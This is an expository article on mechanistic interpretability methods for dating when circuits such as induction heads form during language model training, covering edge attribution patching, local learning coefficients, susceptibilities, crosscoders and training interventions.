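Scoring heads requires knowing which attention pattern to look for, while a circuit search requires only the task. The search treats the model as a graph in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges carry each node's output to later nodes. The graph for GPT-2 small, a model often used in this research, has 32,491 edges. Patching them one at a time at 154 checkpoints would take about five million experiments.

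Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the results instead. Suppose that node $u$ has the output $z_u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ on the corrupted one. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L(x)$$

where $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input on the clean prompt $x$. This is LCA's product of movement and slope, but with activations moving instead of parameters. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

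The estimate fails where the loss is locally flat. Suppose the loss is $\max(0,1-z)$, where the activation $z$ is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Changing $z$ from 2 to 0 raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the slope at $z=2$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues address this with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. It works as follows:

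1. Run the model on both prompts and save every node's output.
2. Blend the two prompts' token embeddings to make inputs that are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent clean.
3. Run the model forwards and backwards on each blend, and record the gradient at every node's input.
4. For each edge, average the five gradients at the receiving node and multiply by the difference between the sending node's corrupted and clean outputs.
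5. Build a circuit from edges with large absolute scores, and remove any nodes that are cut off from the input or the output.
6. Run the clean prompts again with every edge outside the circuit carrying its corrupted value, and see how well the model still performs.

With $x'$ for the corrupted prompt's embeddings and $x$ now for the clean prompt's, the score is

$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}\nabla_v L\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{5}(x-x')\big)$$

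If $z$ in the example moves in proportion to the blend, the five gradients are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is −0.4. Multiplying that average by the change of −2 gives 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

The search uses absolute scores because an edge that worsens performance is still part of how the model handles the task. The last step intervenes on the model directly, so it can expose a circuit built on poor estimates. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits preserved the model's performance at least as well as EAP's, although circuits from the slower patching experiments sometimes did better than both. Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit could share most of its nodes with a reference circuit and still perform poorly. The same could happen when comparing checkpoints, so each circuit still needs to be tested, even when the two overlap heavily.

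Another limit is that EAP and EAP-IG both need a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out. It is hard to see what that prompt would be for a capability such as writing a coherent story.

### Why a circuit can be found too early

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran EAP-IG on the Pythia checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80 per cent of the whole model's performance. They warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model does the task poorly, are generally not meaningful.

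The reason is visible in the formula that Hanna and colleagues use for faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit preserves:

$$F=\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are the whole model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the circuit's score. Suppose a trained model has a logit difference of 3 on clean prompts and −3 on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores 1.8. Then $F$ is 4.8/6, or 0.8. If an early checkpoint scores 0.02 and −0.01, and a circuit scores 0.014, $F$ is again 0.8, but the circuit has preserved a difference of only 0.024. A random change of 0.03 in the circuit's score would change $F$ by 1.

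The search will still return a circuit at such a checkpoint, because some set of edges will happen to pass. A researcher should set a minimum gap between $b$ and $b'$ and search only at checkpoints where the gap exceeds that minimum. Head scores do not depend on this gap, so they are more useful before the model can do the task.

### Ablation against random heads

Xu ablates the selected heads as a group to test whether the model relies on them, since high selectivity alone does not show this. As a control, Xu removes the same number of random heads from the same layers, because some layers are more sensitive to any damage. Removing every head in those layers gives an upper limit on the effect.

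In a model with 124 million parameters, accuracy on the test with A and B was 16.1 per cent. Removing six selected heads lowered it to 0.85 per cent, and removing six random heads from the same layers lowered it to 10.6 per cent, more than a third of the drop caused by removing the selected heads. Three of the selected heads were previous-token heads, and removing any one of those three lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

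Ablating heads one at a time can miss their combined effect. In a smaller model that Xu trained to recall a code word, removing four heads reduced accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent, but removing only the most important one reduced it to 60 per cent. Removing a control group of four heads made almost no difference. When Xu repeated the training with five other random seeds, the method selected a different set of heads each time, so a head's position in one run is a poor guide to where to look in another.

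The same tests work at earlier checkpoints, but low accuracy makes them noisy. The final Pythia 1B gets only about 4 per cent of the induction test right, and Xu notes that at this level one random control group can shift the result by several points. Xu therefore compares the selected heads with four to eight control groups. The logit of the right token would be a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

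### How Olsson and colleagues dated induction heads

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues used the prefix-matching score to find when induction heads formed during training. Their small models had one to six layers and trained for about 10 billion tokens, with 200 checkpoints each. Their larger models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters but only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, most of them at twice the step count of the previous one.

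"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context. Early in training, the gain was less than 0.15 nats, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. It then grew abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there, regardless of model size. A gain of 0.4 means the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

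This happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or between 1 and 3 billion in the small models, and induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also had a bump there, where it began falling faster again after flattening out. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump.

The predictions also changed as expected. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared in the passage. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

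Olsson and colleagues graded each line of evidence separately. These are their ratings for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear in the same window | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | None |
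| The heads also handle abstract patterns | None | None | Plausibility |
| The mechanism explains the effect | Weak | None | None |
| Large models resemble small ones | None | None | Analogy |

The ablations are the best evidence, but they cover only the small models because ablating every head of the large ones at every checkpoint would have taken too much compute. For the large models, the evidence is mostly timing, and with 15 checkpoints, two changes can easily seem to coincide. Olsson and colleagues also suggest a possible common cause. The models may have learned at that time to combine attention heads across layers, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at once.

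They acknowledge that the case is weaker for the end of training than for the window itself, because the components that produce the in-context learning score could still change after the window even though the score stays constant.

The window is later than Aoyama and colleagues' equation predicts. For the small models, which trained on batches of about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, the equation gives a start at about 0.4 billion tokens instead of 1 to 3 billion. The gradual increase in the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens may have delayed the start, and the sequences were four times as long as any used to fit the equation.

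### Layer 4, head 4 of Pythia 1B

Xu follows single heads through training with selectivity and a second measure, the participation ratio, which shows how varied a head's outputs are. Xu records the head's output at the final A in each of the 2,000 test sequences and stacks the outputs into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$. The participation ratio is then

$$\mathrm{PR}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

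PR is 1 if every output lies along a single direction, and 4 if the outputs vary equally along four directions. If 90 per cent of the total lies along one direction and 10 per cent along another, PR is about 1.4. A head that always produces the same output therefore scores 1, while one that copies a different random token in each sequence should score much higher.

The head with the highest induction selectivity in the finished Pythia 1B is head 4 in layer 4. Its history includes these checkpoints:

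| Step | Tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 10,000 | 20.97 | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 38,000 | 79.69 | 26.4 | 147.9 |
| 143,000 | 299.89 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

Xu uses a threshold to date the head's formation to 6.3 billion tokens, but the head could have crossed that threshold at any point between 1.07 billion and 6.3 billion. Scoring the head at Pythia's public checkpoints for steps 1,000 and 2,000, or about 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, could narrow the interval.

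In Xu's noise measurements, the most selective head in Pythia 1B already scored 125 at step 1,000, so at least one induction head had formed by 2.1 billion tokens. Xu does not identify the head, and it may not be layer 4, head 4.

The head's selectivity at step 512 is 3.9, already above the usual range of noise. This fits Aoyama and colleagues' equation, which gives a start at about step 390 for Pythia. In their experiments, training text with more repeated word pairs made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began. Dating by a threshold would therefore give an earlier date for a model trained on such text, even if its heads started to form no earlier than another model's.

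### Is the early rise a warning?

The participation ratio jumps from 2.6 to 27 by 0.54 billion tokens, well before selectivity does. According to Xu, selectivity takes about 12 times as many tokens to jump. Since both changes happened between checkpoints, the true factor could be from 2 to 47. Xu sampled ten final induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and reports that in all of them the participation ratio rose one or two checkpoints before selectivity reached the threshold.

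This pattern is consistent, but it is not yet usable as a warning. All ten heads were in the final circuit, so the sample cannot show how often a rise occurs in heads that never join the circuit. Xu found that many other heads have high participation ratios, including some in the first two layers and attention sinks, which put much of their attention on the first token regardless of content. In Pythia models, the ratios of some first-layer heads start at around 60 because their attention is random, then fall during training.

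Layer 4, head 4 gives another reason for caution. At 0.54 billion tokens, its selectivity was 0.2, so it attended less to B than to an average position. Its outputs must have varied for some other reason, perhaps because it was attending to the random filler. The participation ratio then halved before rising again. The first rise may have reflected an early stage of the induction head, or an unrelated function that the head later lost.

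A modest rise in selectivity is a more specific signal because it shows that the head has begun to attend to the required position. Most heads with such a rise still do not become strongly selective. At step 1,000, 20 of Pythia 1B's 128 heads scored above the noise level, but only three passed the threshold of 50 at the end of training. Either signal would be a good reason to save checkpoints more often during a live run, but neither would show that an induction head was about to form.

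### What tracing backwards leaves out

The history of layer 4, head 4 starts from a head that matters in the finished model and works backwards. That is a reasonable way to study the head, but a poor way to find out which heads first provided the capability. Consider three invented heads with the following selectivities:

| Head | When the capability appears | Midway | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
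| P | 170 | 150 | 180 |
| Q | 160 | 90 | 5 |
| R | 2 | 40 | 110 |

The final circuit contains P and R. A researcher who traced only those two backwards would conclude that P provided the capability at first and that R joined later. The researcher would miss Q, which was nearly as selective as P when the capability appeared. Ablation could also mislead the researcher, because removing P from the early checkpoint might do little damage while Q was still working. The researcher might then decide that attention heads were not responsible.

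Xu found a similar case in Pythia 1B, where head 7 in layer 5 scored 164 at 6.3 billion tokens, almost as high as head 4 in layer 4. Its score later fell to about the threshold.

The remedy is to screen all the heads at every checkpoint, list every head that ever passes, and plot each one's full history. The ablations should also use the heads that pass at the checkpoint being tested. Screening takes little extra computation, because one run over the test sequences gives the attention of every head. For circuits, the remedy is to repeat the EAP-IG search at each checkpoint instead of testing the final circuit on earlier checkpoints.

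Scoring every head at every checkpoint also creates more chances for false positives. Pythia 1B has 128 heads and 154 checkpoints, which makes 19,712 scores for a single attention pattern, and some will be high by chance. Requiring a head to score high on two independent sets of sequences would remove many of these. Requiring high scores at neighbouring checkpoints would also help, but could discard a head that showed the pattern only briefly.

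A fresh screen can still miss heads that contribute through an attention pattern other than the one it measures. In OLMoE, head 15 in layer 3 attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token instead of the token that followed that occurrence, so its induction selectivity never exceeds 1. But removing it from the final model reduced accuracy on the induction test by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads from the same layer. Once the model can do the task, a circuit search can find such heads because it scores their effect on the answer.

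## Finding what develops without naming the mechanism in advance

Head scores start from a known attention pattern, and circuit searches start from a known task. Developmental interpretability, which Barez and colleagues list among six research orientations in the field, instead starts by looking for stages in training, using a measure that isn't tied to any particular skill. Researchers then ask what formed in each stage.

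### The local learning coefficient

Much of this work uses the local learning coefficient (LLC), which estimates how many effective degrees of freedom a model has near its current parameters. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

Consider a model with two parameters at a minimum where the loss is zero, and measure the area of nearby settings whose loss is below some small $\epsilon$. If the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, it rises in every direction, and the area is a disc of size $\pi\epsilon$. Dividing $\epsilon$ by four cuts the area to a quarter. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, the second parameter has no effect, and the low-loss area is a strip of width $2\sqrt\epsilon$. Dividing $\epsilon$ by four now only halves it. The LLC is the exponent $\lambda$ in

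$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $V$ is the area, or the volume if there are more parameters, and $c$ is a constant. (Some minima add a logarithmic factor.) The first loss has an LLC of 1 and the second an LLC of ½.

| Loss near the minimum | Shape | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | Bowl | 1 |
| $100w_1^2+w_2^2$ | Narrow bowl | 1 |
| $w_1^4+w_2^4$ | Bowl with a very flat bottom | ½ |
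| $w_1^2$ | Trough | ½ |

The LLC measures how quickly the low-loss region shrinks as the allowed loss decreases. It does not measure curvature, which is why the narrow bowl has the same LLC as the round one.

Nobody can measure that volume directly in a model with millions of parameters. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimate the LLC from the average loss of slightly altered copies of the model:

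$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $w^*$ is the checkpoint, $L_n$ the loss on $n$ examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over settings $w$ drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

The factor $n\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling avoids high loss, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly it is pulled towards the checkpoint. The researchers draw the samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). They start at the checkpoint and repeatedly take a small step down the gradient, adding a pull back towards the checkpoint and random noise.

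With $n\beta=100$ and no tether, the average loss is 0.01 in the bowl and 0.005 in the trough. Multiplying by 100 gives 1 and ½. In the narrow bowl, the loss coefficient along $w_1$ is 100 times as large, but the samples stay ten times closer to the bottom in that direction. These effects cancel because the loss depends on the square of the distance.

### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with two attention layers, no MLP blocks and about 3 million parameters. They estimated its local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout training and divided training into five stages, placing a boundary wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model that matched these stages.

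| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predictions came to match the frequencies of word pairs |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | The model began using token positions and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads developed |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads developed and in-context learning improved |
| 5 | 17,000 to the end | They found no significant change |

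In the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit had already begun to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of the circuit. The LLC fell during the third stage, which suggests that the model became simpler, but Hoogland and colleagues could not explain how.

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, each with a different random seed. In three of the runs, the last stage split further. The exact boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how close to flat the curve has to be.

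This is decent evidence that the LLC can date important changes without a test for each one. Identifying the changes still took prior knowledge, because Hoogland and colleagues recognised the induction circuit using attention scores that earlier researchers had designed for it. If an unfamiliar mechanism formed in the fifth stage, those scores would not have detected it. The LLC of a whole model also shows only when something changed, not which head or layer changed.

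### Measuring one head at a time

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) adapts the LLC to find where in the network a change happens as well as when. The weight-refined LLC is computed by sampling only over the parameters of one head and holding all others fixed. The data-refined LLC is computed using the loss on a different kind of text, such as code. The two refinements can be combined.

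They applied this to the same small model, which has eight heads in each layer. The heads' curves started out similar and then separated. A clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types of head that Wang and colleagues had identified independently: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and multigram heads. Multigram heads mostly memorise common sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps. In the second layer, coefficients were higher for heads that had memorised more of these sequences and lower for heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction.

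At the end of training, the model's two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and looked at which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these more often involved repeated punctuation and special characters.

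With the refined coefficients, they also found heads whose function had changed during training. They trained a one-layer model, which can predict only simple multigrams, and measured the larger model's heads on its output. From the third stage onwards, the coefficients measured on this text fell for the multigram heads in the first layer, which suggested that these heads were losing information about simple multigrams. Ablation supported this for one of them. At step 8,500 it helped to predict one set of multigrams, but by the end of training removing it mainly damaged the prediction of closing brackets.

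A second-layer head also specialised in bracket matching. Wang and colleagues replaced the signal it received from the first-layer multigram heads, leaving the multigram heads' other connections alone. By late in training, this damaged predictions for nested brackets but had little effect on simple ones. The first-layer heads had apparently gone from memorising sequences to supplying information to the second layer. A researcher who examined only the finished model would have had no reason to suspect that these heads had once memorised sequences.

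### What the coefficient can miss

The estimates depend on the sampling settings. Steps that are too large can make the estimate explode, and steps that are too small don't spread the samples out enough. With too weak a tether, the samples can drift to a better solution nearby. Settings that work on the final checkpoint can fail on an early one, so Hoogland and colleagues checked their settings at several points in training. Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of their 3-million-parameter model took about 200 GPU hours.

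The tether also brings back some of the dependence on curvature. For a single parameter with loss $a w^2$, the true LLC is ½ whatever the value of $a$, but the formula with a tether gives

$$\frac{n\beta a}{2n\beta a+\gamma}$$

With $n\beta=22$ and $\gamma=100$, close to the values that Hoogland and colleagues give for their language model, this is 0.15 for $a=1$ and 0.49 for $a=100$. The estimate could therefore rise merely because the loss had become steeper. But curvature cannot explain every change in the estimate. In a second small transformer, trained on linear regression problems, the estimated LLC and curvature moved in opposite directions for long periods, and curvature showed only one of the four stage boundaries.

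In theory, the LLC is also defined at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is rarely at one. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) add in *From Global to Local* that existing proofs of SGLD's convergence rely on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks. They tested five sampling methods on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions and whose true LLC is known. A version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each parameter did best, and the samplers still recovered useful information with around 100 million parameters. This is some evidence that the samplers estimate the LLC well, but the same check can't be run on a transformer because its true LLC is unknown. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values.

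Holding the other parameters fixed also causes a problem, because a parameter's refined coefficient can change when the parameter itself has not. Suppose the loss is $(1-\theta_1\theta_2)^2$ and $\theta_1$ is already 1. While $\theta_2$ is 0, changing $\theta_1$ has no effect on the loss, so its refined coefficient is 0. Once $\theta_2$ reaches 1, the coefficient of $\theta_1$ is ½, although $\theta_1$ is still 1. In the same way, a previous-token head's coefficient could rise only because an induction head had begun to use its output.

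The coefficient can also stay constant while a capability moves from one component to another. In the earlier example of a model that predicts $u+v$, with loss $(1-u-v)^2$, $v$ gradually replaces $u$. Throughout the exchange, altering either parameter alone raises the loss by the square of the change, so both have a refined coefficient of ½. This is true even at the start, when $u$ makes the whole prediction and $v$ contributes nothing. The refined LLC measures how precisely the loss constrains a component, not how much the component does. Wang and colleagues needed ablation to establish the roles of their heads.

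### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, relate each head to particular kinds of text. Suppose that the training data contained slightly more legal text. The parameter settings that fit the data well would shift a little, and so would the average loss from altering one head. The susceptibility of that head is the rate of this change:

$$\chi_C=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\Delta L)$$

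Here $h$ is the share of new data and $\phi_C$ is the rise in overall loss when only the parameters of component $C$ change. $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The second equality makes the method practical because it removes the need to retrain the model. The researcher samples altered versions of the head around an existing checkpoint, as for the refined LLC, and calculates how $\phi_C$ and $\Delta L$ vary together.

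The new data can be as narrow as one token in one context. Suppose that three alterations to a head raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and that they raise the loss on the chosen token by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 more than that. The alterations that raise the overall loss most also raise the loss on this token most, so the covariance is positive, about 0.0007, and the susceptibility is its negative, −0.0007. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average before interpreting the signs. They then take a negative value to indicate that the head supports the prediction, and a positive value to indicate that the head suppresses it.

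They calculated these values for many tokens and every head of the same small model, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns. The first pattern accounted for over 95 per cent of the variation in each layer and was nearly uniform across heads. It mostly separated the starts of words from their endings. The second accounted for only 1.8 per cent in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second, but it distinguished the induction heads, the previous-token heads and a current-token head that works with them. These heads supported repeated sequences, while the others tended to suppress them. The second pattern also identified the induction circuit in three further training runs.

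Earlier work had already found these heads, so the result is a successful check rather than a discovery. It is still useful because the analysis used no definition of an induction head.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the susceptibilities over training, with 16 values for each token in context, one per head. They used UMAP, an algorithm that draws a map in which points with similar values lie close together, and compared the maps from four checkpoints. At step 9,000, tokens that continue a repeated sequence were still mixed with the others. By step 17,500, they formed a distinct band along one side of the map, and the second pattern accounted for 6.4 per cent of their variation, up from 2.3 per cent.

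The underlying numbers changed before the map did, so a researcher relying on the map alone would date the circuit too late. The average susceptibility for repeated sequences began to rise slowly around step 2,000 and rose quickly sometime before step 10,000. The connection between the previous-token and induction heads also strengthened gradually from about step 2,000, whereas the attention scores changed mostly after step 8,500.

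By step 9,000, the maps also showed a structure that nobody had been looking for, a group of spaces and line breaks that had separated from the main body of tokens. These were spaces that followed other spaces. By the end of training, the map arranged them roughly by how many came before, so the model had apparently learned to count them. Runs of spaces are common in code, and the importance of this structure probably depends a lot on how the model's tokeniser splits them up.

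Susceptibilities therefore show when a structure develops and, for induction, which heads are involved. Where the network learns to count spaces is much less clear, because the structure seems to involve many heads and there is no account of how it works. UMAP can distort distances, so the numbers behind a map matter more than its shape. Measuring susceptibilities also requires separate samples for each component, and Baker and colleagues say the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies susceptibilities to Pythia 14M and reports clusters for hundreds of patterns in ordinary language, mathematics and code. Pythia 14M is considerably larger than the earlier 3-million-parameter model, but it is still far smaller than a large language model.

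### Crosscoders trained on several checkpoints

Unlike POLCA, crosscoders work with activations instead of the loss. They build on sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce two dictionaries with no simple way to match their entries.

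A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, feed it the activations $x_c$ that each checkpoint $c$ produces for the same text:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\mathrm{enc}}x_c+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat x_c=W^c_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b^c_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

All the checkpoints share the vector $f$, which lists how active each feature is. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder $W^c_{\mathrm{dec}}$, so the same feature can point in different directions at different times. Training rewards accurate reconstructions $\hat x_c$ and penalises active features in proportion to the length of their decoder vectors. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint, its decoder vector there shrinks towards zero, so the lengths show when a feature is present.

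A feature can be present without affecting a task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimate the indirect effect (IE) of removing it, which is the change in the log-probability of a wrong answer minus that of the right one. To compare checkpoints, they calculate the relative indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_{i,c}=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_{i,c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_{i,c'}|}$$

If removing feature $i$ has effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 at three checkpoints, its scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Effects of 0.003, 0.001 and 0 would give the same scores, so Bayazit and colleagues first select features with large effects. The score also ignores sign, so a feature that hurt performance early and helped later would appear to have had the same role throughout.

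They applied the method to Pythia 1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, using tests of subject–verb agreement. Accuracy rose from about 50 per cent at 128 million tokens to over 90 per cent at 4 billion, and then stayed roughly level. These are some of the features they labelled by hand:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
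| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied more on features for particular words and word fragments, and later more on features for grammatical categories. Many of the 100 most important features mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, as one would expect from the similar accuracy, but many others mattered at only one of the two. The model kept answering correctly while the features behind its answers changed, which an accuracy curve would not have shown.

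The dates are coarse. A feature that appears only at the last checkpoint could have formed at any time during the preceding 282 billion tokens. Early features are also harder to interpret, and the labels involve some judgement. Bayazit and colleagues also note that they estimate the indirect effect using gradients, which do not guarantee a causal relationship.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used more checkpoints and less hand labelling. They trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Some features existed in the randomly initialized network and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and most of those lasted for over 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

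Around step 1,000, the features also changed direction, ending up almost at right angles to where they had pointed before. That step, at about 2.1 billion tokens, falls between the first two checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues compared. A method that looked for the same direction at both checkpoints would have missed many of the features present in both.

Before this turning point, the model mostly learned how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Hoogland and colleagues used an unrelated method and found the same first stage in a much smaller model, which makes it more likely that the stage is real.

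The dates for induction agree less well. In Pythia 6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features followed, as expected, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But Pythia 1B already has a strongly selective induction head by step 1,000. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since induction heads form at about the same time in models of very different sizes. A head can probably copy repeated tokens in general long before the middle layer has a stable feature for any particular kind of repetition. Using features to date the capability could therefore give a step number ten times too high.

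Ge and colleagues also found that the features contributing to a single task change during training. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first in Pythia 160M. Features that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase, appeared later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different times. Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted the task at checkpoints throughout training.

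Crosscoders thus show when each feature develops, but only in the layer the researcher chose to study. Bayazit and colleagues used only the middle layer. Ge and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on each of the 12 layers of Pythia 160M, and found that most features in the first two layers existed from the start, while most middle layers followed the pattern described above. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, use sparse autoencoders to compare layers, checkpoints and model sizes together. Even crosscoders trained on every layer locate a feature only in the residual stream, where every earlier head and MLP block may have contributed to it. To find the components that write the feature, researchers need to use patching or ablation at the checkpoint where it first appears.

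## Testing the location by intervening in training or swapping parts between checkpoints

Patching and ablation show which components a checkpoint relies on, but not whether the capability appeared because those components formed. To test that, researchers have to change training or combine parts of the model from different checkpoints.

### Why timing and ablation leave the cause open

Suppose an attention head's selectivity and a test score rise over the same thousand steps. The head may have raised the score. But the two curves would look the same if a previous-token head in the layer below had just formed, enabling both this head and an unmeasured one that raised the score.

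Ablating a head in the final model doesn't establish that the capability was learned there, because the model may have come to depend on that head long after learning the task, and other heads may compensate for its loss. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads did not eliminate the capability in any model tested. The loss ranged from 3.6 per cent of the measured gain, in GPT-2 large, to 63.7 per cent.

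Repeating the ablation at every checkpoint gives a fuller history. But *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is still only correlational evidence about learning, because the experimenter has not changed the training run.

### Making induction heads easier or harder to form

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that an induction head no longer needed a previous-token head. Normally, the key at each position comes from that position alone. They gave each head $h$ one extra trainable number, $\alpha^h$, which blends in the key from the position before:

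$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. If the proportion is 0.3, the key at B's position is 30 per cent B's own key and 70 per cent the key of A, the token before it. A query for A can therefore match the key at B's position within a single layer.

If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models with the new keys should acquire it and deeper models should acquire it sooner, and both happened. This is better evidence than the shared timing in ordinary runs, because the experimenters changed when induction heads could form and in-context learning shifted too. However, the new keys also help with anything else that depends on the previous token. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the large gain in in-context learning, and that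 large models might have other mechanisms.

Researchers can also use the training data to control whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues found that this depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliable the repetitions are. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) kept the text the same but removed most of the reward for copying. If a pair of tokens had already occurred in the passage, the model's prediction of the second token did not count towards the loss. In a passage that repeats "Mr Dursley", the model would still read the second "Dursley" but would not be trained to predict it.

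They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with this masking, which removed 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the loss. They tested both on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". In some tasks the right answer often appears among the examples by chance, so they also ran a version that excluded such cases.

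| | Ordinary training | Copying masked |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that ever exceed a prefix-matching score of 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Average accuracy on the 34 tasks, end of training | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A third model, with the same number of tokens masked at random, scored 93.5 per cent on repeated random tokens at step 5,000. The drop in copying was therefore caused by which tokens were masked, not how many. When the answers were excluded from the examples, the first two models also began to improve on the 34 tasks at about the same time.

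This result limits what Olsson and colleagues' experiment can show. Their score for in-context learning compares the loss late in a passage with the loss early in it. Şahin and colleagues found that the sudden improvement in this score disappears when they leave out tokens that copying could predict. The architectural change is therefore good evidence that induction heads produce the gain from copying, but much weaker evidence that they let a model infer a rule from examples.

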